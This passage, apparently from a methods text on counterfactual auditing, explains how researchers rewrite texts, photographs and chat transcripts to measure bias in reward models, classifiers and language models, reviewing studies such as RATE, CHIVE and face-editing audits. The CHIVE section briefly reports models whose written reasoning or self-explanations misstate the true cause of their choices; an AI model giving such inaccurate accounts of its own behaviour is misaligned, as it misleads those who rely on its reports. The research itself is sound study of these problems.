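A second rewrite puts the attribute back. If the resulting text differs from *y*(1) by an error ε₁, the second rewrite minus the first is

*R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)) = τ + ε₁ − ε₀

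The errors cancel if they are equal on average. In the vowel example, τ is 0 and correcting the typos adds 2.0 points to each rewrite's score, so ε₀ and ε₁ are both 2.0. For a text that starts without the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, and the auditor subtracts the second score from the first. The average treatment effect is the mean of these differences over all the texts.

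Reber and colleagues prove that the estimator is correct on average under two assumptions. First, the off-target changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o may correct typos always or only sometimes, as long as it is equally likely to do so when adding the attribute as when removing it. Second, the reward must be additive, meaning that it is the sum of two parts:

*R* = *r*(target attribute, features the rewriter leaves alone) + *s*(features the rewriter may change)

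Under this assumption, correcting the typos adds the same amount whether or not the review starts with a vowel.

### When the errors do not cancel

The first assumption fails if a rewriter tends to add bullet points when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. A reward model might give one point for bullet points and nothing for length. If 80% of the longer versions have bullet points and 20% of the shorter ones do, RATE will estimate the effect of length as 0.6 points.

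In a similar example from Reber and colleagues, the original answer listed what a degree in criminal justice enables a graduate to do. To make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o listed what the degree leaves a graduate "unable to" do, and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. A second rewrite restored the positive wording, and the reward rose to 0.109. The estimated effect of positive sentiment is about 0.07 with one rewrite or two, but it may reflect the answer's accuracy instead of its sentiment.

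The second assumption fails if tidying a text changes how much the target attribute matters. These are invented rewards for four versions of a review:

| | With typos | Without typos |
|---|---|---|
| Negative review | 2 | 3 |
| Positive review | 2 | 5 |

Suppose being positive raises a review's score by 2 points if the review has no typos, but has no effect if it does. If half the real reviews have typos, the average effect is 1 point. But the rewriter corrects all the typos, so RATE estimates the effect as 2 points. That estimate is accurate for reviews without typos, but in use the reward model would also score reviews that have them.

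Yes-or-no decisions break the additivity assumption too. Suppose a hiring model with a pass mark of 5 gives a man's CV 4.5 points and the matching woman's CV 5.5, so only the woman's passes. If rewriting adds 2 points to each, both pass, and the effect on the decision disappears. The auditor should therefore apply RATE to the underlying score or log-odds where possible. Even then, errors cancel only on average, so the method cannot show that sex changed the decision on a particular CV.

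### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on IMDB film reviews by adding typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they misspelled more of the words, using a single rewrite gave an increasingly negative estimate of the effect of starting with a vowel. The naive method, which compares the average rewards of reviews that do and do not start with a vowel without rewriting any, did the same. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

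In the second test, the researchers treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of a review's length, which should not affect the classifier's score. They selected about 9,000 reviews at a time. At first, long reviews were equally common among the positive and negative ones. The researchers then shifted the balance until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate rose steeply as the imbalance grew. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards, while RATE's did not.

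A third test used answers that people had rated for helpfulness. The true effect of helpfulness on the reward was unknown, but it should not have changed when the researchers made the helpful answers in the sample more complex. The naive estimate rose anyway. The estimates from both rewriting methods changed much less, and RATE's changed the least.

These results support the method when the main rewriting error is something like spelling correction, which GPT-4o makes in both directions. They provide less evidence about attributes such as sentiment, which are harder to change without affecting the content.

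### Do reward models favour long answers?

Many researchers have reported that reward models prefer longer answers. Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than in naive comparisons. They suggest that the apparent length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of those comparisons, since longer answers also tend to differ in other ways.

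The published scores cover eight randomly chosen answers from a collection of plain-language explanations. One answer was a roughly formatted list of the advantages of solid-state drives. GPT-4o's longer version raised the reward from 0.134 to 0.174, but shortening that version again lowered it only to 0.163, so most of the gain remained. Averaged over the eight answers, being longer raises the reward by an estimated 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two.

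Eight answers are far too few to settle the matter, and the drop could have another cause. The shortened list still explained a point that the original had only named, so the second rewrite probably kept some of the added length. A smaller change in length would produce a smaller effect even if the reward model did favour long answers. Dividing each change in reward by the change in word count would help separate the two explanations.

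*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting on a different set of reward models and on language models acting as judges. The models preferred the wordier answer in 60.1% of pairs and the one formatted as a list in 89.5%. People also tended to prefer the lists, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, so a strong preference is not always a mistake.

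One of their sample edits shows why length is hard to isolate. The short answer lists better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and less stress as benefits of regular exercise. The longer version also mentions jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. If lengthening adds information and shortening removes it, double rewriting will count the value of that information as an effect of length.

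More recent evidence suggests that reward models may no longer share a single direction of length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They measured how often each model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, first with a correct answer of ordinary length (171 words on average) and then with a wordier version written by Llama 3.1 8B (477 words). An older model did better when the correct answer was wordy, but several newer ones did worse, possibly because their developers had overcorrected for length bias. But Fein and colleagues rewrote only the correct answers, and only once, so the newer models' worse results may be partly due to the way Llama pads a text.

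### Restricting and filtering the edits

An auditor can limit what the model can change instead of correcting for rewrite errors afterwards. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes a method in which the model rewrites only the phrase that expresses an opinion, such as changing a battery that "lasts all day" to one that "drains quickly". A program then puts the new phrase back into the original sentence, so GPT-4o's tendency to correct typos elsewhere could not affect the result. This works for an opinion expressed in one phrase, but not for an attribute like length.

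When the whole text has to change, auditors can reject bad rewrites. *VoirDire* (2026), which tests language models that act as judges, includes an edit that makes Yelp reviews more concise. The rewriter must keep every fact, number, name and claim, and the researchers accept a pair only if it meets constraints that include limits on length and word overlap. These limits catch a rewrite that drops half the review, but they could easily miss one that makes the review more polite.

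In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) test proposed explanations of a reward model's preferences by editing answers in both directions. To test whether the model rewards concrete examples, they add examples to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and remove them from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Let *e* be the true effect of the examples and *b* the effect of rewriting itself. Adding examples changes the score by *e* + *b*, and removing them changes it by −*e* + *b*. Both scores can move as predicted only if *e* is greater than |*b*|, so a general bonus for tidy writing cannot produce both changes by itself.

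For one reward model, 45.6% of GPT-4o's explanations passed when the rewriter added the behaviour, but only 35.6% passed in both directions. By the two-direction standard, an auditor who only added behaviours would have wrongly accepted about a fifth of the explanations that passed. But the stricter test can reject true explanations whose effect is smaller than the rewrite error.

### Generating pairs in bulk

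Language models can also suggest which attributes to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline to test decisions on job, loan and university applications. One language model reads a few applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision. For each attribute, the pipeline produces two versions of every application, one that promotes the attribute and one that reduces or removes it. A judge model discards attributes whose edits introduce other differences. The pipeline then checks for a net effect using a McNemar test, corrected for multiple tests.

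The pipeline found known biases by sex and race as well as less familiar ones, such as a preference for applicants who speak Spanish. It tested sex in several ways, including changing pronouns, adding a phrase such as "male Director" and changing the first name from Neil to Neila. Four of the versions it reported for Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women, by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points. Because these versions agree, it is less likely that one odd edit caused the result. The name change alone could have done so, since Neila is a much rarer name than Neil.

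The pipeline let some unlikely inputs through. In one pair of loan applications, it gave an applicant called Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. But an auditor would need to repeat the test with more typical combinations of name and religion to know whether the gap holds for most real applicants.

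### CHIVE

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, which starts with an unexpected response and looks for its cause, whereas the pipelines above start with an attribute and look for its effects. CHIVE runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each for the evaluation data. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out surprising behaviour and investigates it by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times, and collecting another 30 responses after each edit.

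One prompt asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The parameter called "max" was not actually the maximum, and randomNum(10, 2) returned whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. With "upper" and "lower", it appeared in about 57%, which suggests that names implying a range caused the error. Removing all the surrounding code made little difference.

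Karvonen and colleagues check the edits in several ways before using them for evaluation:

1. Before the experiments start, they fix a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour. A separate model answers it for every response, so the investigator cannot adjust the definition to suit the results.
2. A judge model checks whether each edit matches its description and whether the experiments isolate the claimed cause. It scores each investigation five times, and only those averaging at least 8 out of 10 remain.
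3. Another model compares the original and edited prompts and describes the difference without knowing what effect it had. It also flags edits that changed more than one thing. About 90% pass.
4. An agent makes the edit again from the description alone and runs the new prompt. About 90% of the results reproduce.

The fourth check has a similar purpose to a paraphrase baseline. Another filter removes explanations that are too vague, such as a loose association between several story elements and a character's name. It has a much larger effect than the other two filters on individual edits. For Gemma, applying this filter and balancing the true and false claims reduced the number of claims about the effects of edits from 4,433 to 1,637. The checks for reproducibility and multiple changes then reduced it to 1,294.

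The judges are language models too, so the 90% figures reflect only the problems they detected. CHIVE has some further protection because it counts an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moves by 15 or less. Correcting a typo will seldom move the rate by 50 points. But the same design could not detect a 3-point gap in hiring, since the difference between two sets of 30 responses has a standard error of about 13 points when the behaviour occurs half the time.

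Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test explanations. A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with Gemma and asked whether a particular edit would change Gemma's behaviour. Opus's predictions had an AUC of 0.814. Three tools that interpret Gemma's activations did no better, with AUCs of 0.808 to 0.812. The researchers also trained two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour. Those explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled stronger models, although they helped weaker ones make predictions.

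A model's written reasoning can be misleading as well. A version of Qwen that reasons before answering had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and gave the show's popularity as a reason. When CHIVE moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. This edit needed no rewriting, so corrected typos or changes of tone could not explain the difference.

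## Can one feature of a photograph be changed alone?

Changing the apparent sex or race of a face in a photograph means changing thousands of pixels at once, so auditors have a generative model redraw the picture. These models learn which features go together in their training photographs. If most of the women in those photographs have long hair and make-up, a model asked for a female face may add both.

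Image editors that follow written instructions can still change more than they were asked to. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (Shuo Chen, Fengming Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that "add glasses" can also alter a person's hair and skin, and that "remove the sign" can shift the lighting of a whole scene. The researchers retrained one open editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, with rewards that penalised both missing changes and unrequested ones. In 600 test edits, the change outside the intended area fell by only 8.4%.

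When a photograph of a man is edited to look female, whether longer hair counts as an off-target change depends on which effect the auditor wants to measure. The auditor should leave the hair, make-up and earrings as they were to measure the effect of facial features alone, but change them along with the face if the audit is about everything that usually goes with looking female. A full beard is so unusual on a female face that the edit has to remove it, and the comparison then includes the effect of the beard. Starting from photographs of clean-shaven men avoids this.

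### Redrawing a photograph in three steps

As in the haemoglobin example, a causal image model infers the hidden background, sets the attribute and recomputes the rest. The labels record a few attributes, such as sex and age. The background is everything else in the picture, including the pose, the lighting and the shape of the nose. One common design is the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder network compresses the photograph into a code that stands for the background. The auditor changes a label, and a decoder network redraws the picture from the old code and the new label.

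No photograph shows what a particular man would look like as a woman, so researchers usually train these models only to reproduce the input photograph. Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024), in *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, point out that the decoder can then ignore the label, because a detailed code already contains everything needed to reconstruct the photograph. Traces of the old attribute can also remain in the code and leave, for example, a hint of stubble in the female version.

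Diffusion models, which draw a picture by removing noise in many small steps, can carry out the same procedure. The model first runs in reverse and turns the photograph into the noise from which it would have drawn it. The auditor changes the label, and the model removes the noise again. Because the new label often has too little effect, researchers strengthen it with a technique called guidance. At each step the model estimates the noise with the labels, ε(*c*), and without them, ε(∅), and then uses

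(1 − ω)ε(∅) + ωε(*c*)

A weight ω above 1 pushes the picture further towards the labels. But *c* contains all the labels, including those that should stay as they were. In a picture labelled "female" and "smiling", guidance meant to make the face more female can also widen the smile. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, call this attribute amplification. They divide the labels into groups *c*ₘ, each with its own weight:

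ε(∅) + Σₘ ωₘ[ε(*c*ₘ) − ε(∅)]

The auditor can then give sex a higher weight than the smile. Xia and colleagues report fewer unintended changes in ordinary and medical images. But the method requires a label for every attribute it protects, so it can't control earrings separately if nobody has labelled them.

### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

Pearl's theory implies three properties, or axioms, that counterfactuals must have. *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) turns them into scores that can be computed without a photograph of the true counterfactual. Let *f*(*x*, *a*, *a*′) be the picture a model produces from a photograph *x* when its attributes change from *a* to *a*′, and let *d* measure the difference between two pictures.

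- **Composition:** if no attribute changes, neither should the picture. The error is *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*, *a*, *a*)).
- **Effectiveness:** the new picture should have the requested attributes. If *C*ₖ is a classifier that reads attribute *k* from a picture, the error is *d*ₖ(*C*ₖ(*f*(*x*, *a*, *a*′)), *a*′ₖ), where *d*ₖ compares two values of that attribute.
- **Reversibility:** changing an attribute and changing it back should restore the original. The error is *d*(*x*, *f*(*f*(*x*, *a*, *a*′), *a*′, *a*)).

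Some edits cannot be reversed. If an edit adds dark glasses, the new picture no longer shows the eyes, and even a perfect model could not restore them from that picture alone.

Monteiro and colleagues tried the scores on pictures of handwritten digits in random colours, where the attributes were the digit and its hue. These are some of the results for changing the digit:

| Model | Composition error | Correct digit after the edit | Reversibility error |
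|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its input unchanged | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.00 |
| Decoder that never sees the original picture | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 |
| VAE | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 |
| GAN (a generator trained to fool a critic) | 4.92 | 94.3% | 9.22 |

A model that returns its input unchanged scores perfectly on composition and reversibility. It fails only on effectiveness, because its output shows the requested digit about 10% of the time, as expected by chance among ten digits. The decoder in the second row has the opposite fault, producing the requested digit but changing the handwriting.

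Editing real faces requires a compromise between these extremes. Monteiro and colleagues edited smiles in photographs of celebrities with a larger VAE, whose code has 42 parts. When the VAE inferred all 42 from the photograph, the composition error was 3.7 and the smile classifier's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection, was 0.85. When it inferred only eight, the F1 score rose to 0.93, but the composition error rose to 20.9. An auditor who chooses an editor because it makes strong edits may therefore get a picture of a different person.

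In another version of the digit pictures, each digit had its own typical colour, as men and women have typical hair lengths. When one VAE changed the digit, it also changed the colour, and the average error in hue rose from 1.5% of the colour range to 14.2%. Giving 1% of the digits random colours reduced the error to 3.9%. Rebalancing the training data so that digit and colour were independent reduced it further to 3.1%. For a face editor, the equivalent would be to include some long-haired men and short-haired women and show them more often in training.

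The classifiers that measure effectiveness can learn the same correlations. Trained on the correlated digits, Monteiro and colleagues' classifier recognised 90.7% of digits correctly, down from 99.2%. This hardly affected the ranking of the models, but it could be more serious with faces. If a classifier recognises women by their long hair, an edit that only lengthens a man's hair will get a high effectiveness score.

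An editor can also do well on all three measures and still be unsuitable for an audit. Suppose it adds earrings whenever it makes a man look female and removes them when it changes him back. It leaves the photograph alone when no attribute changes, produces female faces, and restores the original man. The scores will not reveal the added earrings unless the auditor has a label for earrings. Double rewriting had the same problem, because it cannot cancel an off-target change that depends on the direction of the edit.

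### Different counterfactuals from the same photographs

Even a model that satisfies all three axioms perfectly may not give the right counterfactual. Suppose hair length and face width vary independently within each sex and both follow a bell curve. Let *h* and *w* be a person's hair length and face width, measured in standard deviations above the average for their sex. To turn a man into a woman, Model A keeps both numbers, while Model B replaces *h* with −*w* and *w* with *h*.

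| | Hair length | Face width |
|---|---|---|
| The man in the photograph | +2 | 0 |
| The same person as a woman, model A | +2 | 0 |
| The same person as a woman, model B | 0 | +2 |

Model A produces a woman with very long hair and a face of average width, while Model B produces one with hair of average length and a very wide face. If both models convert all the men, they produce the same population of women, because a pair of independent bell curves looks the same after a quarter turn. So no collection of photographs can show which model is right. Both models are also invertible, so they satisfy the three axioms exactly.

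A counterfactual is identifiable if every causal model that fits the data, under the stated assumptions, gives the same answer. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) presents assumptions meant to guarantee this for outcomes as complex as images. In the basic case, no unrecorded factor may influence both the attributes and the rest of the picture, and the distribution of the hidden background is fixed in advance. The model must also turn that background into pictures by the route that moves the points least, measured by total squared distance. Under some smoothness conditions, only one such route exists. In the example, this rule selects model A, which moves nothing.

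We cannot confirm from photographs that this rule is true. If the sexes were related as in model B, the rule would give nearly every man the wrong female counterpart.

However, an auditor measuring a direct effect does not need to know what this man would have looked like as a woman. Model A isn't ideal for this measurement either, because it turns a man whose hair is long for a man into a woman whose hair is long for a woman, lengthening the hair by several centimetres. That change is appropriate for a total effect but off-target in an audit of facial features alone.

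De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on a problem with known answers, in which a model is given one point on an ellipse and has to predict the others. An earlier method had an average error of 607%. Theirs had an error of 0.76%, compared with 2.30% for a similar model without the least-movement rule.

They then edited chest X-rays to change the patient's sex, which should not affect how well a classifier can recognise the patient's race. Edits made with an earlier image model changed the classifier's AUC by 11.4 percentage points from its value on real X-rays, while edits made with their model changed it by 0.6. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues caution that good scores of this kind do not establish that the images are causally valid.

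### Grids of synthetic faces

An auditor can also accept that the generator will make mistakes, and measure them. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues took this approach early on in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), which re-examined a well-known finding about software that classifies faces as male or female. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems on portraits of African and Scandinavian parliamentarians and found by far the most errors for dark-skinned women. But few of the light-skinned women in those portraits had short hair, so the systems might have been reacting to hair length.

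Balakrishnan and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a model that generates a face from a list of numbers. People rated 5,000 of its faces for attributes such as age, skin colour and hair length. The researchers used the ratings to calculate a direction for each attribute. Moving a face's numbers along the hair-length direction, for example, would lengthen the hair. Their first direction for hair length also made faces more masculine as the hair got shorter. They corrected this by making each direction perpendicular to those calculated for the other attributes.

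They then generated 1,000 grids of eight faces, each with one face for every combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated every attribute of every face, and the researchers used these ratings instead of the values they had requested, so a face requested as female but seen as male counted as male. They removed children, ambiguous faces and faces that looked fake, which left 5,335 pictures.

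They tested two research classifiers that had shown the same pattern of errors as the commercial systems on a copy of the parliamentary portraits. For each one, they fitted a logistic regression,

log-odds of an error = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ*x*ⱼ

where each *x*ⱼ stands for an attribute people had rated. The coefficient βⱼ estimates the effect of one attribute with the others held fixed. Gender, hair length, age, make-up and facial hair all affected the errors, but skin colour had a negligible effect.

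To reduce the disparity, a developer who looked only at the parliamentary portraits might collect more photographs of dark-skinned women. The grids instead suggest a shortage of photographs of short-haired women and long-haired men of every race. The original disparity doesn't disappear, however. If a system fails on short-haired women, and dark-skinned women in a population wear their hair short more often than lighter-skinned women do, it will still fail more often on dark-skinned women.

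The conclusion about skin colour also has limits. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not run the commercial systems on the grids. StyleGAN2 was trained on mostly white faces, so it may generate a narrower range of dark-skinned faces than photographs would show.

The ratings exposed some off-target changes, such as beards that appeared when the generator lengthened men's hair. Because people had rated facial hair, the regression could adjust for it. The generator also tended to add earrings when it turned dark-skinned men into women. The researchers noticed this only after collecting the ratings, so they had no earring ratings to use in the adjustment. If the classifiers associated earrings with women, the earrings would reduce errors on dark-skinned women, which could hide a real effect of skin colour.

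### Changing only the face

Haodong Chen, Qiang Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, started from real photographs instead. They chose eight pictures for each of six occupations, from cook to chief executive. They then had Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image redraw each face in ten versions, covering five races and two genders, and told it to preserve the clothes, background, pose, expression and approximate age.

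To check the 480 results, they compared pictures derived from the same photograph. The mean difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, so the editing was concentrated in the face, as intended. But these averages cover areas of very different sizes, and if the face fills less than about 13% of a picture, the total change is greater outside it than inside. A faint change across the whole background may be harmless, whereas a new collar would add little to the average but might strongly affect a model judging income.

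The comparison also doesn't measure what changed inside the face. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model to label expressions and found that 12.1% of the faces had a different expression from the most common one among versions of the same photograph. Removing those faces had little effect on which groups a model rated as safe to approach. The researchers acknowledge that apparent age may also have changed. GPT-4o identified the intended race and gender in 97.9% of a sample, which shows that the edits worked but not that they were minimal, since an exaggerated face would be even easier to classify.

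Editing only the face may put a woman's face on a body that looks male. In one robustness test, the gender gap in predicted salaries was about a third larger when the new face did not match the gender of the person in the original photograph. The gap remained when the genders matched, so mismatches explain only part of it.

Chen and colleagues used the pictures to audit five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first task, a model received two versions of the same photograph and chose the person likely to have the higher income. The models favoured male faces, often chose white men and rarely chose Black women. In about 79% of Gemini's pairings between demographic groups, one group won more than nine times out of ten. When asked whom they would feel more comfortable approaching for directions, the models favoured female faces instead.

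The wording of the task limits what we can infer from these choices. The models were prompted to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements reflected stereotypes. A model could reproduce stereotypes under this instruction without using them when it makes a decision.

In a later task, closer to a real decision, the model received an occupation, a short biography and one of the altered portraits, and recommended a salary. Race had a significant overall effect for Llama 3.2 90B, but neither race nor gender did for GPT-5 or Gemini. Some effects within single occupations may have cancelled out in the overall results. Six of the 18 tests on individual occupations were significant for Gemini, more than chance would normally produce, compared with only one for GPT-5.

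Even the significant results are less certain than they look. Each altered face appeared with 50 biographies, but the statistical tests did not account for this repetition. If the editor accidentally made one face look tired, the change would influence all 50 recommendations. Helm and Priebe found the same problem when many simulated shoppers read the same sentence.

Chen and colleagues also had a second image editor, from OpenAI, redraw 12 of the photographs. They then compared the direction of the race and gender gaps in a multiple-choice task where models guessed a person's salary or education. In 5 of 12 comparisons, the two editors agreed on the direction only half the time, as expected by chance. Much of this disagreement could be noise, because there were only two photographs per occupation. But an auditor who had used only one editor would have reported a direction that the other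 did not confirm.

Ordinary photographs can mislead too. The gap between Gemini's salary guesses for Black people and its guesses overall was about five times as large in an existing set of ordinary photographs as in the edited set, probably in part because of clothing and background. For education, however, the gap was about twice as large in the edited set.

Flipping a photograph horizontally provides a baseline, much as paraphrasing does for text, because it doesn't change the person's race, gender or clothes. Flipping still changed about 18% of the salary guesses and 9% of the education guesses, but the gaps between groups did not change significantly.

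### Keeping an edit inside a mask

Some audits test whether a model relies on the objects it mentions when it explains an answer. In *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026), one model attributed its answer about a racket to the strings. An image editor replaced the strings with a solid surface like a table tennis bat's, and the researchers repeated the question. The model gave the same answer and again cited the strings.

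A program checks every edit before it counts:

1. A detector finds the object in the picture and a second model traces its outline. The program widens this outline slightly to form a mask.
2. The program lines up the two pictures, in case the editor has shifted the whole scene.
3. It marks each pixel as changed or unchanged, using differences in colour and local structure.
4. It accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the mask have changed and fewer than 30% of those outside.

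If an edit fails, the editor gets one more attempt. This rescues about a fifth of the failures, and the researchers exclude the rest.

The limit on spillover is loose. If the mask covers a tenth of the picture, an edit could pass by altering just over 1% of the picture inside the mask and almost 27% of it outside. The percentages also don't measure what the pixels show. Turning a distant traffic light from red to green alters very few pixels, but it could change the right answer to a question about driving.

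A mask cannot separate changes within the object either. In one driving scene, the editor replaced a grey car with a red bicycle held upright by a person. This edit is a compound treatment because it changes the vehicle's type and colour and adds a pedestrian. That hardly matters for testing whether the model's output still includes a car, but an auditor could not use the pair of images to measure how the vehicle's type affects a braking decision.

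Ding and colleagues compared the program's verdicts with those of two people on 128 edits. The program agreed with one person on 89.8% of them and with the other on 95.3%, while the two people agreed with each other on 86.7%. This supports using the program instead of a person to check whether the intended edit took place. It is weaker evidence that the program can find subtle changes elsewhere in the photograph, because people may overlook those too.

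Six models answered 300 questions, with up to two edits for each question. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, giving a consistent answer and explanation 60% of the time, while the others scored between 44% and 57%. A model could be consistent without changing its answer. For example, if it recognised a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it could still call it a car after the headlights were removed, as long as it stopped citing them.

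Changing the editor moved Gemini's score by only about one percentage point. Replacing the language model that chose the edits and judged the answers lowered the score by 6 to 8 points. The editor mattered much less here than in the audit of faces, probably because a failure rate near 40% is easier to reproduce than a small gap between two groups.

Excluding failed edits can also bias the score. Small or partly hidden objects are probably harder to edit cleanly, and models may make more mistakes about them too, so the score would describe the easier cases. An auditor should report how many edits were excluded for each kind of picture and, in an audit of race or sex, for each group.

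### Traces of the image generator

An audited model may also react to signs that a picture is artificial. Balakrishnan and colleagues were concerned about this, so they asked people to rate how fake each face looked and removed faces with an average rating of "likely fake" or worse. But they note that changes too subtle for people to notice can alter a classifier's output, so removing obvious fakes is not enough.

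As with rewritten texts, it is safer to compare two edited pictures than an edited picture with the original. Chen and colleagues left the source photographs out of their comparisons. However, the editor may still leave stronger traces in some pictures than in others. Redrawing a white man as a Black woman changes most of his face, while redrawing him as a white man changes little of it. If a model gives lower salaries to heavily edited faces, the result could look like bias against Black women.

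An auditor can test whether heavy editing causes the penalty by using source photographs of people from every group. If it does, the penalty should fall on edited images of white men when the source is a Black woman. The auditor can also create the image equivalent of a matched paraphrase by having the editor redraw each person as a different individual of the same race and sex, changing about as many pixels as the edit being tested.

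## What if the model wrote part of the text being edited?

The résumés and photographs in the audits so far existed before the model processed them, but in a conversation the model has written part of the input. If an auditor changes the user's name in the first message, the rest of the transcript still contains the model's replies to the user with the old name.

### Freezing or regenerating the replies

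Suppose a student gives his name as Anthony and asks a chatbot to suggest projects for his ECE class. The chatbot takes ECE to mean electrical and computer engineering and lists electronics projects. Anthony asks what the first one would cost, and the chatbot answers. An auditor wants to know how the last reply would differ if the student were called Melissa.

ECE can also mean early childhood education, so the chatbot might have given Melissa a list of activities for children. The auditor can keep the old list and regenerate only the last reply, or regenerate both replies. In this invented example, the chatbot lists electronics projects for 80% of Anthonys and 50% of Melissas. The table shows how often its last reply includes an itemised budget.

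| | After a list of electronics projects | After a list of children's activities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony | 70% | 10% |
| Melissa | 66% | 6% |

Overall, 58% of Anthonys get a budget. The figure falls to 54% if the auditor changes the name but keeps the original lists, and to 36% if the auditor changes the name and regenerates the lists. The 4-point drop is the direct effect of the name, given the conversation Anthony had. The 22-point drop is the total effect, and 18 of those points come from the chatbot's different first reply.

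Both rules can produce strange transcripts. A frozen reply may greet Melissa as Anthony, which the auditor can correct, or it may be one the chatbot would almost never give her. Such text is off-policy, meaning the model would not have produced it at that point. Half the Melissas get the electronics list, so freezing it is reasonable here. If only 1% did, the audit would measure how the chatbot behaves in a conversation that rarely happens.

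If the model's replies are regenerated, the user's later messages may no longer fit them. "How much would the first one cost?" makes sense after either list, but a question about resistors would fit only one of them. An auditor can have another language model play the user, but the result then depends partly on that model's prediction of how Melissa would write.

### Names and dialects in single messages

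In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the problem by testing only the first reply. They point out that a whole chat can't be replayed under a new name, because a different first response might have led the user to write something else. They took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated responses as if the system had stored a different user name. The ECE request comes from their paper.

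A language model compared the responses and judged whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. The researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes to cancel out random variation. For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% of pairs over random English prompts. It was highest in open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded 2%. The other five models stayed below 1% in every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the accuracy or clarity of the responses.

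These low rates are for first replies only, and a small difference could grow or shrink as a conversation continues. The wording of a request also matters. When Eloundou and colleagues changed "5" to "some" in the ECE request, the difference between the names disappeared.

A stored name also doesn't show how a person writes. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models short texts in African American English or Standardized American English, none of which mentioned race, and asked about the speaker. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its Standardized American English version had "I am so happy" instead.

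The twelve models tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they were also more likely to convict these speakers and to sentence them to death. Yet when asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive stereotypes. An audit that stated the speaker's race could therefore have missed the prejudice.

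Changing a text's dialect changes several things at once. It alters the grammar and spelling, and makes the text less like most of the models' training data. Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features of the dialect separately, including the habitual "be" and "finna" for the immediate future. Each feature evoked the stereotypes, and texts with more of the features evoked them more strongly. A general bias against dialects or non-standard English could not adequately explain the results.

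In a conversation, the auditor would have to change the dialect of every user message, not only the first. The assistant may also have adapted its style to the user's, so replies left unchanged could still show traces of the old dialect.

### Longer transcripts

Many newer audits still use single messages. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), for example, places a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before a fixed request. *AgentFairBench* (2026) examines what agents do rather than what they say, but it too varies only the name in a fixed profile.

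Leaving the rest of a long transcript unchanged is easier to justify when the audited model wrote none of it. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests models that grade calls between customers and human agents. GPT-4o finds the turns that reveal the agent's name, gender or habits of speech, such as saying "um". The auditors then change only those cues, or insert new ones at random points. The customer might have spoken differently to another agent, but that doesn't matter if the audit is testing whether the cues change the grade for the same call.

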